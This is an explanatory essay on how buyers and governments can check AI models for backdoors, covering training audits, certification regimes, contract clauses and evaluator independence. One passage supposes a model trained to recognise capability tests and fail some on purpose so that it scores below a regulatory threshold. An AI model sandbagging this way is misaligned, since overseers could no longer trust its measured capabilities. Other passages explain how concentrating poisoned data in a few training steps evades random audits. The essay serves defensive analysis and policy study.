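In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the parameters after every step and repeat about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The method almost always detected substituted data when there was enough of it for poisoning, but the attacks in that test were spread evenly over the run.

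Tampering is harder to catch when it is concentrated in a few training steps. If a developer adds undeclared examples to 250 different steps, auditors who repeat a random 1% of steps have about a 92% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer puts all the examples into five steps, the chance is about 5%. Examples concentrated this way might not create the backdoor, but auditors can't assume they will fail.

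Liu and Sharma's fast version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the record. They assume that the developer can't forge or alter it, which is a bold assumption about someone who controls the whole machine. The paper cites a 2003 scrambling method that cryptanalysts broke within about a year.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, would make this kind of trust unnecessary, but they are still far too slow for full training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's, would take more than two years even for a model that small.

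### Training runs that repeat exactly

Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, follows the approach of reproducible builds. Its developers fixed the order of the data, the order of additions in every sum, and the random numbers, so that every step gives the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. They published a hash for every step, so anyone can repeat a step and check for an exact match.

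At the reported speeds, one of the GPUs that trained Open-1B would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and about two and a half years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. But Gensyn saved the full parameters only every 100 steps, so an auditor may need about a day to get from the last saved version to the step they are checking.

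Making training exactly repeatable made it 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B scored 25.4 on a set of tests where OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9. The released run also covers only the first stage of training, so a company that fine-tunes Open-1B could still add a backdoor unless it made its own training repeatable too.

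A version of Thompson's problem also applies to the library that performs Open-1B's arithmetic, which is proprietary. If the library handled particular data differently, every auditor who used it would reproduce the result and report a match. To detect this, someone would have to write a second library from a public specification of the same arithmetic and check whether the two agree.

Later work has sharply reduced the overhead. Rhyner and colleagues observed that the order of a sum doesn't matter if there is no rounding. Their system checks whether the GPU's ordinary result was already exact and recalculates it if the check can't confirm this. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. In speed tests on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the method increased the time per step by 12% to 61% in the main settings. Two hundred steps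 is a tiny part of a real training run, but the results suggest that exact repetition need not multiply the training time.

| Method | Models tested | Extra cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute | Small additions of data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million | 20–40% more time for the trainer | Auditor repeats the whole run |
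| Su and colleagues | Language and image models | 14.3% more compute | Deviations within the permitted range |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Trust in a program on the developer's computers |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 5.2–6.8 times as slow | Needs many auditors |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 to 14 billion | 12–61% more time per step | Exact match shown for only 200 steps |

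Even a perfect check would confirm only that the developer followed the declared recipe, and the declared data could still contain poisoned documents. Open-1B's seed was 42, a common choice among programmers, and did not come from a public draw.

### What a signature on a model proves

A developer can digitally sign a model file so buyers can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds signed statements about the data, code and settings, tied to a hash of the exact file so that nobody can attach them to another model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training service that automatically produces a signed bill of materials, which lists a model's components.

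These tools let a buyer confirm that a reseller delivered the model an evaluator tested. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the lists also show which models used it. But they don't show that the model is sound. A developer can truthfully sign a model that contains a backdoor, and a signature on the altered ScreenOS would have been genuine, because Juniper released the software. A detailed log doesn't solve this either. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of training but acknowledges that checking the record doesn't establish that the training was done correctly. Buyers with only remote access have no file to check.

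### Different vendors, same mistakes

A buyer who can't rebuild a model could compare its answers with those of another vendor's model. This works best if the two rarely make the same mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common. In one collection of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

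*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers to each of these questions, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. Instead, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, but shared training data could also produce the pattern.

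Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, and each question has nine possible wrong answers. If their errors were independent and random, they would give the same wrong answer about once in 3,600 questions. If instead the second model were wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in nine out of ten of those cases, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 44 questions.

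Comparison should work better against a backdoor that one vendor planted, because another vendor's model is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. It could still fail if both models learned from the same poisoned web pages or were built from the same open-weight model. Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, which makes the backdoor cases hard to find. If two loan models disagree on 5% of a million applications, the bank has 50,000 cases to examine, and a fraudster who used the backdoor 20 times would account for only 20 of them.

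## Certificates and contract terms

A buyer who can't rebuild or fully inspect a product can rely on a certificate from someone who has examined it. The buyer can also negotiate the right to test the product and to stop using it. Cryptographic products have carried certificates since the 1990s, and some certified products had serious flaws.

### How a cryptographic product gets its certificate

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must generally use products validated under FIPS 140. The standard covers cryptographic modules, the chips or software libraries that hold keys and do the encryption. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme, which works as follows:

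1. The vendor draws a boundary around the module and describes what is inside it in a public document called a security policy.
2. The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it.
3. The laboratory checks that the module's algorithms give the correct outputs for a set of test inputs.
4. It then checks the other requirements, such as how the module erases keys and tests itself. At the higher of the four security levels, the casing must also reveal or resist tampering.
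5. Government staff review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

The certificate, normally valid for five years, lists the exact version of the module, its security level and the systems on which the laboratory tested it. FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the standard, stated that conformance did not ensure that a module was secure.

A flaw outside the certified boundary can make a certified product insecure. In January 2010 the German company SySS showed that anyone could unlock several encrypted USB drives that had FIPS 140-2 certificates. The encryption on the drives worked, but the password was checked by a program on the user's computer, which was outside the boundary. The program then sent the drive the same unlocking code, whatever the password was.

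The Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408, covers many other kinds of security product. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against what threats. The vendor again pays a licensed laboratory, and a national agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reviews the work and issues the certificate. Seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the evaluators had to check the vendor's claims. A product certified at a higher level has more evidence behind its claims, but it does not necessarily claim stronger security.

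### Flaws in certified products

Validation made the problem with Dual EC worse, because NIST refused to certify products that used safer constants. The test compared a module's output with the output that the standard's P and Q would produce, so a module using any other Q would have failed.

The laboratory that tested OpenSSL's broken Dual EC generator had presumably run it in a special test mode. When the bug became known in December 2013, OpenSSL's developers said they would not fix it, partly because changing a validated module takes considerable money and effort. They had started removing Dual EC instead.

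A more damaging failure involved chips from the German company Infineon, found in identity cards, passports and laptops. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library built each one with a shortcut:

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the first 39 or more primes, depending on the key length, and the chip chooses k and a at random. The formula greatly limits the remainders p can leave when divided by M. If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders, but Infineon's formula would allow only 12. With the real M for a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime has only about 99 bits of randomness.

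Matúš Nemec and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published the flaw and their attack, ROCA, in October 2017. The attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder, and then recovers k with a method that Coppersmith, of IBM's DES team, published in 1996. Replacing M with one of its smaller divisors keeps the number of guesses manageable. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core and a 2,048-bit key about 141 years, but an attacker can split the work among thousands of cores. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

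The library had been in use since at least 2012, in products with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. Infineon said that BSI had certified the key-generation function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during the process. Ordinary tests would not have caught the flaw, because the chip's random-number generator worked properly and every key was a valid product of two primes. The researchers found it from outside, by studying large numbers of keys the chips had generated.

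In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on another part of Infineon's library. The attack affects ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Each signature uses a new secret number t. For a signature (r, s) on a message with hash h, anyone who learns t can calculate the private key as (s·t − h)/r, modulo a public number.

To sign, the chip has to invert t, which Infineon's library did with a series of divisions whose number depends on the input. Modulo 17, for example, inverting 16 takes two divisions and inverting 10 takes four. The chip first disguised t with a random mask, but the mask was too weak. Roche recovered the key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gave off. An attacker would need to hold the device for a few minutes, open it and use about €11,000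 of equipment. The risk to most users was therefore low, but certified chips are supposed to resist this kind of attack.

According to Roche, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If the evaluations had been independent and each had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. But they were probably far from independent, because a company that builds a card on a certified chip can rely on the chip's earlier evaluation. Many of the 80 may therefore not have examined the faulty code again.

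Nothing suggests that anyone planted either flaw, but the certificates would have been the same if someone had. A certificate shows that a particular version met listed requirements when a laboratory applied particular tests. Certification rules out many ordinary faults and makes the vendor write down what the product does. It doesn't rule out a weakness in a required algorithm, a flaw that the tests don't cover, or a fault outside the boundary.

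### Certificates for AI

The European Union's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. These include systems that screen job applicants, evaluate people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain regulated products. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

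The assessment covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which includes measures against poisoning. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products whose safety laws already require outside assessment. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system with this mark is therefore usually relying on the seller's own assessment, although authorities can ask for the documents behind it.

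A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, manages its suppliers and corrects problems it finds. They normally return every year and repeat the full audit every three years. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

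| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | One version of a cryptographic module | A laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner |
| Common Criteria | A vendor's security claims about one version of a product | A laboratory, then a national agency |
| EU high-risk assessment | One AI system and its intended use | Usually the provider |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's way of managing AI | A certification body |

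A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 should have some control over who can change its training data, which makes sabotage by one employee harder. Such controls would not stop the company itself from planting a backdoor, and the auditor doesn't test whether a model has a backdoor trigger.

### The US government's AI clause

Contracts can give buyers rights that no certificate provides. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts used across the US government, has written a standard clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's ordinary regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

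The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, AI agent, AI-enabled document tool or similar product, and the model handles government data. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking.

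The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed performance problems. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the tests can cover the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. This matters because a provider's filters and instructions can make the same model behave differently in another product.

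The right to suspend is probably the most useful term against a suspected backdoor, because the government doesn't have to prove anything first. NIST kept Dual EC partly because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. The right to test is weaker, because tests through remote access would almost never find a well-chosen trigger.

The contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, and seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or less capable, or that weakens its safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. If a provider updates a model on 1 March and notices the damage on 20 March, a notice on 27 March is on time, although agencies have used the worse model for almost four weeks. These deadlines don't help agencies learn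 of a backdoor that the contractor doesn't know about, and a contractor that planted one is unlikely to report it.

### Foreign control and three kinds of openness

The clause uses the usual definitions of fully open and open-weight models, under which only a fully open model has public training code and data. It adds a third category, the open-LLM component, which is open-source software that anyone may use, study, change and share.

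Contractors must pass many of the clause's duties down to their subcontractors. For fully open models and open-LLM components, they don't have to pass down the duties about origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. It might cover the Swiss Apertus model, if Apertus counts as fully open even though some of its data has to be obtained from the original providers.

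This distinction is sensible because a reviewer needs the data to look for poisoned examples. But the exception applies to any public material, even if nobody has examined it. Debian's faulty key generator was also open to inspection for almost two years. Even a careful reviewer with everything on the clause's list could miss the backdoor in the random cosine units.

GSA changed its approach to foreign suppliers between drafts. The first draft had a category for American systems, defined in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as those "developed and produced in the United States". The second draft moved towards screening foreign ownership by risk, a change that the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed. It is easier to check where a developer is based than whether its model has a backdoor, but an American employee or a poisoned web page could subvert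 an American model too.

### What the vendors objected to

Many contractors sell products built on another company's model and can't control how that company works. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the clause's first draft, the company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, although its only agreement with that provider was a click-through contract it couldn't negotiate.

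The second draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does. Nvidia objected that the developer of an open-weight model might never see government data or deal with the government, and so could not meet the clause's requirements. PSC also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

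GSA accepted some of these arguments:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors covered | Depended on their role | Only those that handle government data |
| Checking suppliers | Due diligence over developers, operators and others | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
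| Suspension | Until the contractor resolved performance problems | At any time |

The first change largely addresses Nvidia's concern. Under the final definition, a developer that only publishes weights and never handles government data is not a subcontractor. The contractor still has to deal with the model's foreign origin. GSA also limited a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause to 25% of the order's value.

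Some critics remained uneasy about the political terms. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing models for bias but questions the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she thinks could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version less open to political misuse than the drafts, but not free of it. A right to suspend without giving a reason protects an agency that can't prove its suspicions, but it could also let officials punish a vendor they dislike, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

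### Certificates and models that change

A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a flaw may have to send the new version back to the testing laboratory. When Roche published EUCLEAK, Infineon had already written a fix, but as far as he knew the fix had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A customer who insisted on certified software would have had to keep using the vulnerable version for a while.

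Hosted AI models change faster. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire the 29 September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, when the model would be about 14 months old. If certification had started at release and taken a year, buyers would have had about two months to use the certified model.

One solution is to reassess only important changes. The EU's rules will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. This works if someone can tell which changes are important. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred examples added a backdoor that didn't appear in ordinary use, so a change that looks minor may not be.

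GSA's clause gives agencies time to test a replacement while the old model is still running. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide at least 30 days of overlap for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But if an outside provider retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

Buyers can use that time well only if they have enough test cases. Suppose the old model fails 5% of a buyer's cases and the new one fails 8%. With 100 cases, the buyer would expect five failures from the old model and eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases, the buyer would expect 50 and 80. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This test can show that a replacement does the buyer's work worse, but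 a new backdoor would probably not affect the result.

### What a smaller buyer can get

A private firm can't override a large provider's terms of service as GSA can. Zava suggests borrowing parts of the clause anyway, especially the overlap between versions and the right to test the system in service. Some of these terms cost a provider little, and a firm can also ask for others that are common in software contracts:

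| Term | Who could probably get it |
|---|---|
| A named version that stays available until an announced date | Any customer of a provider that offers one |
| Permission to run the buyer's own tests on the live service | Most customers, within usage limits |
| Overlap with the successor, and the right to leave if it fails the buyer's tests | Larger customers, or smaller ones willing to switch |
| Notice of harmful changes within seven days | Larger customers |
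| Written proof that the provider deleted the buyer's data and any model fine-tuned on it | Larger customers |
| A promise that the provider has not knowingly included a hidden trigger | Some customers, since software contracts often rule out malicious code |
| The weights, training data and training records of a closed model | Very few |

The provider's promise that it planted no triggers could be false, but it would give the buyer grounds for a claim if someone later proved otherwise. A firm that buys through a reseller should also ask to see the original developer's retirement notice, because the reseller can't extend the retirement date.

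Buyers should keep their own test cases and a way to run them. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November, the same day Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. A firm that relied on both would have had to replace its model and its testing tools at the same time.

A firm that needs a fixed version but has little bargaining power could run an open-weight model on its own computers. It could check the file's hash, and the parameters would change only when the firm changed them. However, it would have to watch for reports of newly discovered flaws itself, because the developer may not know who has downloaded the model.

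## Who evaluates, and who can overrule them

Most evaluators depend on someone who has an interest in the result. Vendors pay the laboratories that test cryptographic products, NIST has relied on the NSA's expertise, and groups that test AI models usually need the developer's permission to access them. Such an evaluator may still be right, but a buyer needs to know about the dependence to judge how much to trust the evaluation.

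### How the NSA became NIST's adviser

In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting sensitive government information on computers, including unclassified information. Many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 therefore gave NIST the job of writing standards for unclassified federal computers, and told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. Since 2002 the law has required NIST to consult the NSA and several other agencies, partly so that civilian standards fit with those for national security systems, but it doesn't require NIST to follow their advice.

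The two agencies worked out the details in a March 1989 memorandum that favoured the NSA. Each agency would choose three members of a joint working group, which would review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies couldn't agree, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and ultimately to the President. NIST could not act on an issue while it was in dispute, so the NSA could hold up a standard by continuing to object. At a House hearing that May, critics said the memorandum gave the NSA more power than Congress had intended. The agencies signed a new memorandum in 2010.

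NIST proposed the Digital Signature Standard, an early product of this arrangement, in August 1991. The NSA had designed the algorithm, but the public learned the extent of its role mainly from documents that campaigners later obtained through a lawsuit. The proposal fixed the size of a central number at 512 bits. After outside cryptographers objected that this was too small, NIST allowed sizes up to 1,024 bits. The outsiders could correct the NSA because they could read the proposal and knew enough to see the flaw.

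### When advice becomes a decision

The NSA's advice is often useful, as it probably was on the DES S-boxes. But the agency also collects intelligence by breaking encryption, so it can gain from a weakness that only it knows about. NIST can't tell from the advice alone whether the NSA is trying to strengthen a design or weaken it.

Suppose an adviser makes 20 recommendations, of which 19 are sound and one is harmful. A selection body that can't tell them apart has to either follow them all, including the harmful one, or reject them all and lose the 19 sound ones. If the body's own staff can catch harmful advice 80% of the time, and wrongly reject sound advice 10% of the time, it has a 20% chance of adopting the harmful recommendation and loses about two of the sound ones.

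Most organisations without experts would reasonably follow the advice, since it is usually good. But then the adviser is in practice making the decision, even if the law assigns it to the organisation. This is roughly what happened with Dual EC, when Kelsey was working outside his field and the NSA kept the origin of the constants secret. NIST's outside advisers concluded in 2014 that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Hiring more cryptographers helps only if they can see the evidence. When the NSA says its reasons are classified, even an expert at NIST may have to choose between trusting the agency and ignoring its advice.

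### Who judges AI models for the US government

The government has given the NSA a more direct role in testing AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and section 3 of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a scheme for testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. It works as follows:

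1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities. They consult the White House and NIST.
2. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others.
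3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

This reverses the arrangement in cryptography:

| | Cryptographic standards | AI cyber tests under the order |
|---|---|---|
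| Who decides | NIST | The Director of the NSA |
| Who advises | The NSA, other agencies and the public | Other national security and White House officials |
| NIST's part | Writes the standard | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Can outsiders check the criteria? | Yes | No, the benchmark is classified |

The order doesn't list NIST among those the NSA Director must consult about the threshold, although the Director may share assessments with developers and researchers. It also doesn't specify whether access means a copy of the weights or only the ability to send requests, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone hoping to examine a model's internal signals.

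Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declined to join, the definition were too narrow or the review were too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems would create a tempting target. The briefing also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers may therefore not feel entirely free to refuse to take part.

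The scheme measures hacking ability. It doesn't certify models for purchase, and the order doesn't call for backdoor searches. A backdoored model with mediocre hacking skills would fall below the threshold and not be reviewed. A model above the threshold might have no backdoor. Buyers would therefore be mistaken to treat either "covered" or "not covered" as a sign that a model is safe to use.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

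The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

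The NSA has to defend government networks, so it is understandable that it wants access to every model. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help the NSA's offensive teams as much as its defensive ones. An evaluator who finds a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep it for later use. The order requires "appropriate" confidentiality, use and nondisclosure protections, but the public can't see whether the framework limits what the NSA may do with what it learns.

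Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the organisation's argument that the executive branch was choosing who could release or use powerful models without any oversight from Congress or outside experts. This claim goes further than the order's text, which makes the scheme voluntary, but outsiders could not check how officials were applying it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A few days later the government handed over 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who received a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

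The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October, which lists what it withheld:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
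|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the original description may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it examined in early November.

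### NIST's testing centre

NIST has a centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which matches the centre's latest name.

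Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require NIST to publish its results. The centre published some reports but then stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes a small and unsettled organisation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of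 its offices.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the White House could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could be right, since a larger budget wouldn't protect a finding that the White House disliked. Outsiders also find it harder to learn who asked for a change when the reporting line is informal. By contrast, the NSA's advice to NIST on Dual EC eventually turned up in emails and committee records.

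The centre is still doing some work. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

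A small agency can gain a lot from such a partnership, but it also takes on the partner's conflicts of interest. Scale sells testing services to governments and companies, and in 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in it. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem. NIST could reduce the risk by having its own staff repeat a sample of the tests, if enough of them still know how.

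### What secrecy protects

The best argument for keeping a benchmark secret is that a published one soon stops working. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those questions without getting better at the underlying task. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation does not release its test data for the same reason. Attackers could also learn from a detailed, published test of hacking ability which techniques work, or which ones the government considers most dangerous.

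Overfitting is a smaller problem for the order's benchmark than for a leaderboard, though, because a high score brings extra scrutiny instead of customers. A deliberately low score is more worrying. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model can solve 70% of the tasks. If its developer has trained it to recognise and fail a fifth of the tasks it can solve, its score drops to 56% and it avoids the designation. Secret questions make that harder, although a model could still learn to perform badly whenever a task looks like part of a test.

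These arguments justify hiding the test questions but not the procedure. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the questions are like a key, since an agency can replace them if they leak. The procedure for choosing questions, scoring answers and appealing results is more like the cipher, and outsiders have to see it to find its faults. The government could publish the procedure, along with a hash of each set of questions, and release old questions once they are no longer useful. Congress or a court could then check that nobody had changed the questions after seeing a model's answers.

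More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can prepare for a 30-day review, while a competitor that hasn't seen them has to guess. The objection is to secret rules, so the need to keep test questions from leaking doesn't answer it.

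The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has a different concern, which is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order's wording is ambiguous, because "such a determination" may refer only to the threshold. If the Federation's reading is correct, no one outside the agency is in a position to catch an error in either. It proposes two changes:

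- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the models independently. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the Federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre could probably catch a technical mistake, but it would be poorly placed to oppose a decision its sponsor had already made. The proposal would be stronger if the assessor could report disagreements directly to Congress, where members with security clearances could read them.

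### Evaluators who need the developer

A private evaluator may have to please the developer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements.

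Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. An AI evaluator's mistakes are harder to catch than a false pollution reading, because nobody knows how many backdoors a model contains. A buyer could run a similar check by giving the evaluator some models with planted backdoors.

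Developers who choose their evaluators can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. Hiring one evaluator gives the developer a 30% chance of a clean report. Hiring three who work independently raises the chance of at least one clean report to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The developer can then show buyers only a clean report, which misleads them even if every evaluator was honest.

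Evaluators who take no money from developers still need access to their models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies had given it free access and computing credits. A developer who dislikes a report can withhold its next model, and an evaluator can be aware of this without being threatened.

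Deep access can also come with limits on what the evaluator can disclose. For example, a developer might let an evaluator study its internal data, then redact most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors.

The developer might sincerely fear that others would misuse the material, but keeping research methods secret is also in its commercial interest. Readers couldn't tell how much each reason mattered, and would get the evaluator's conclusion without most of the evidence needed to check it. That would still be better than the NSA's assurances about Simon and Speck, because the evaluator didn't build the model and saw the evidence itself. Readers would have more reason to trust an evaluator that disclosed the redactions and had publicly criticised the developer before, because an organisation that simply did what the company wanted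 would be unlikely to do either.

A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's reasoning without making the evidence public. The developer could also agree to release the redacted material once it is too old to help competitors. IBM explained its S-box rules 17 years after DES became a standard. AI methods go out of date much faster, so a year or two might be enough.

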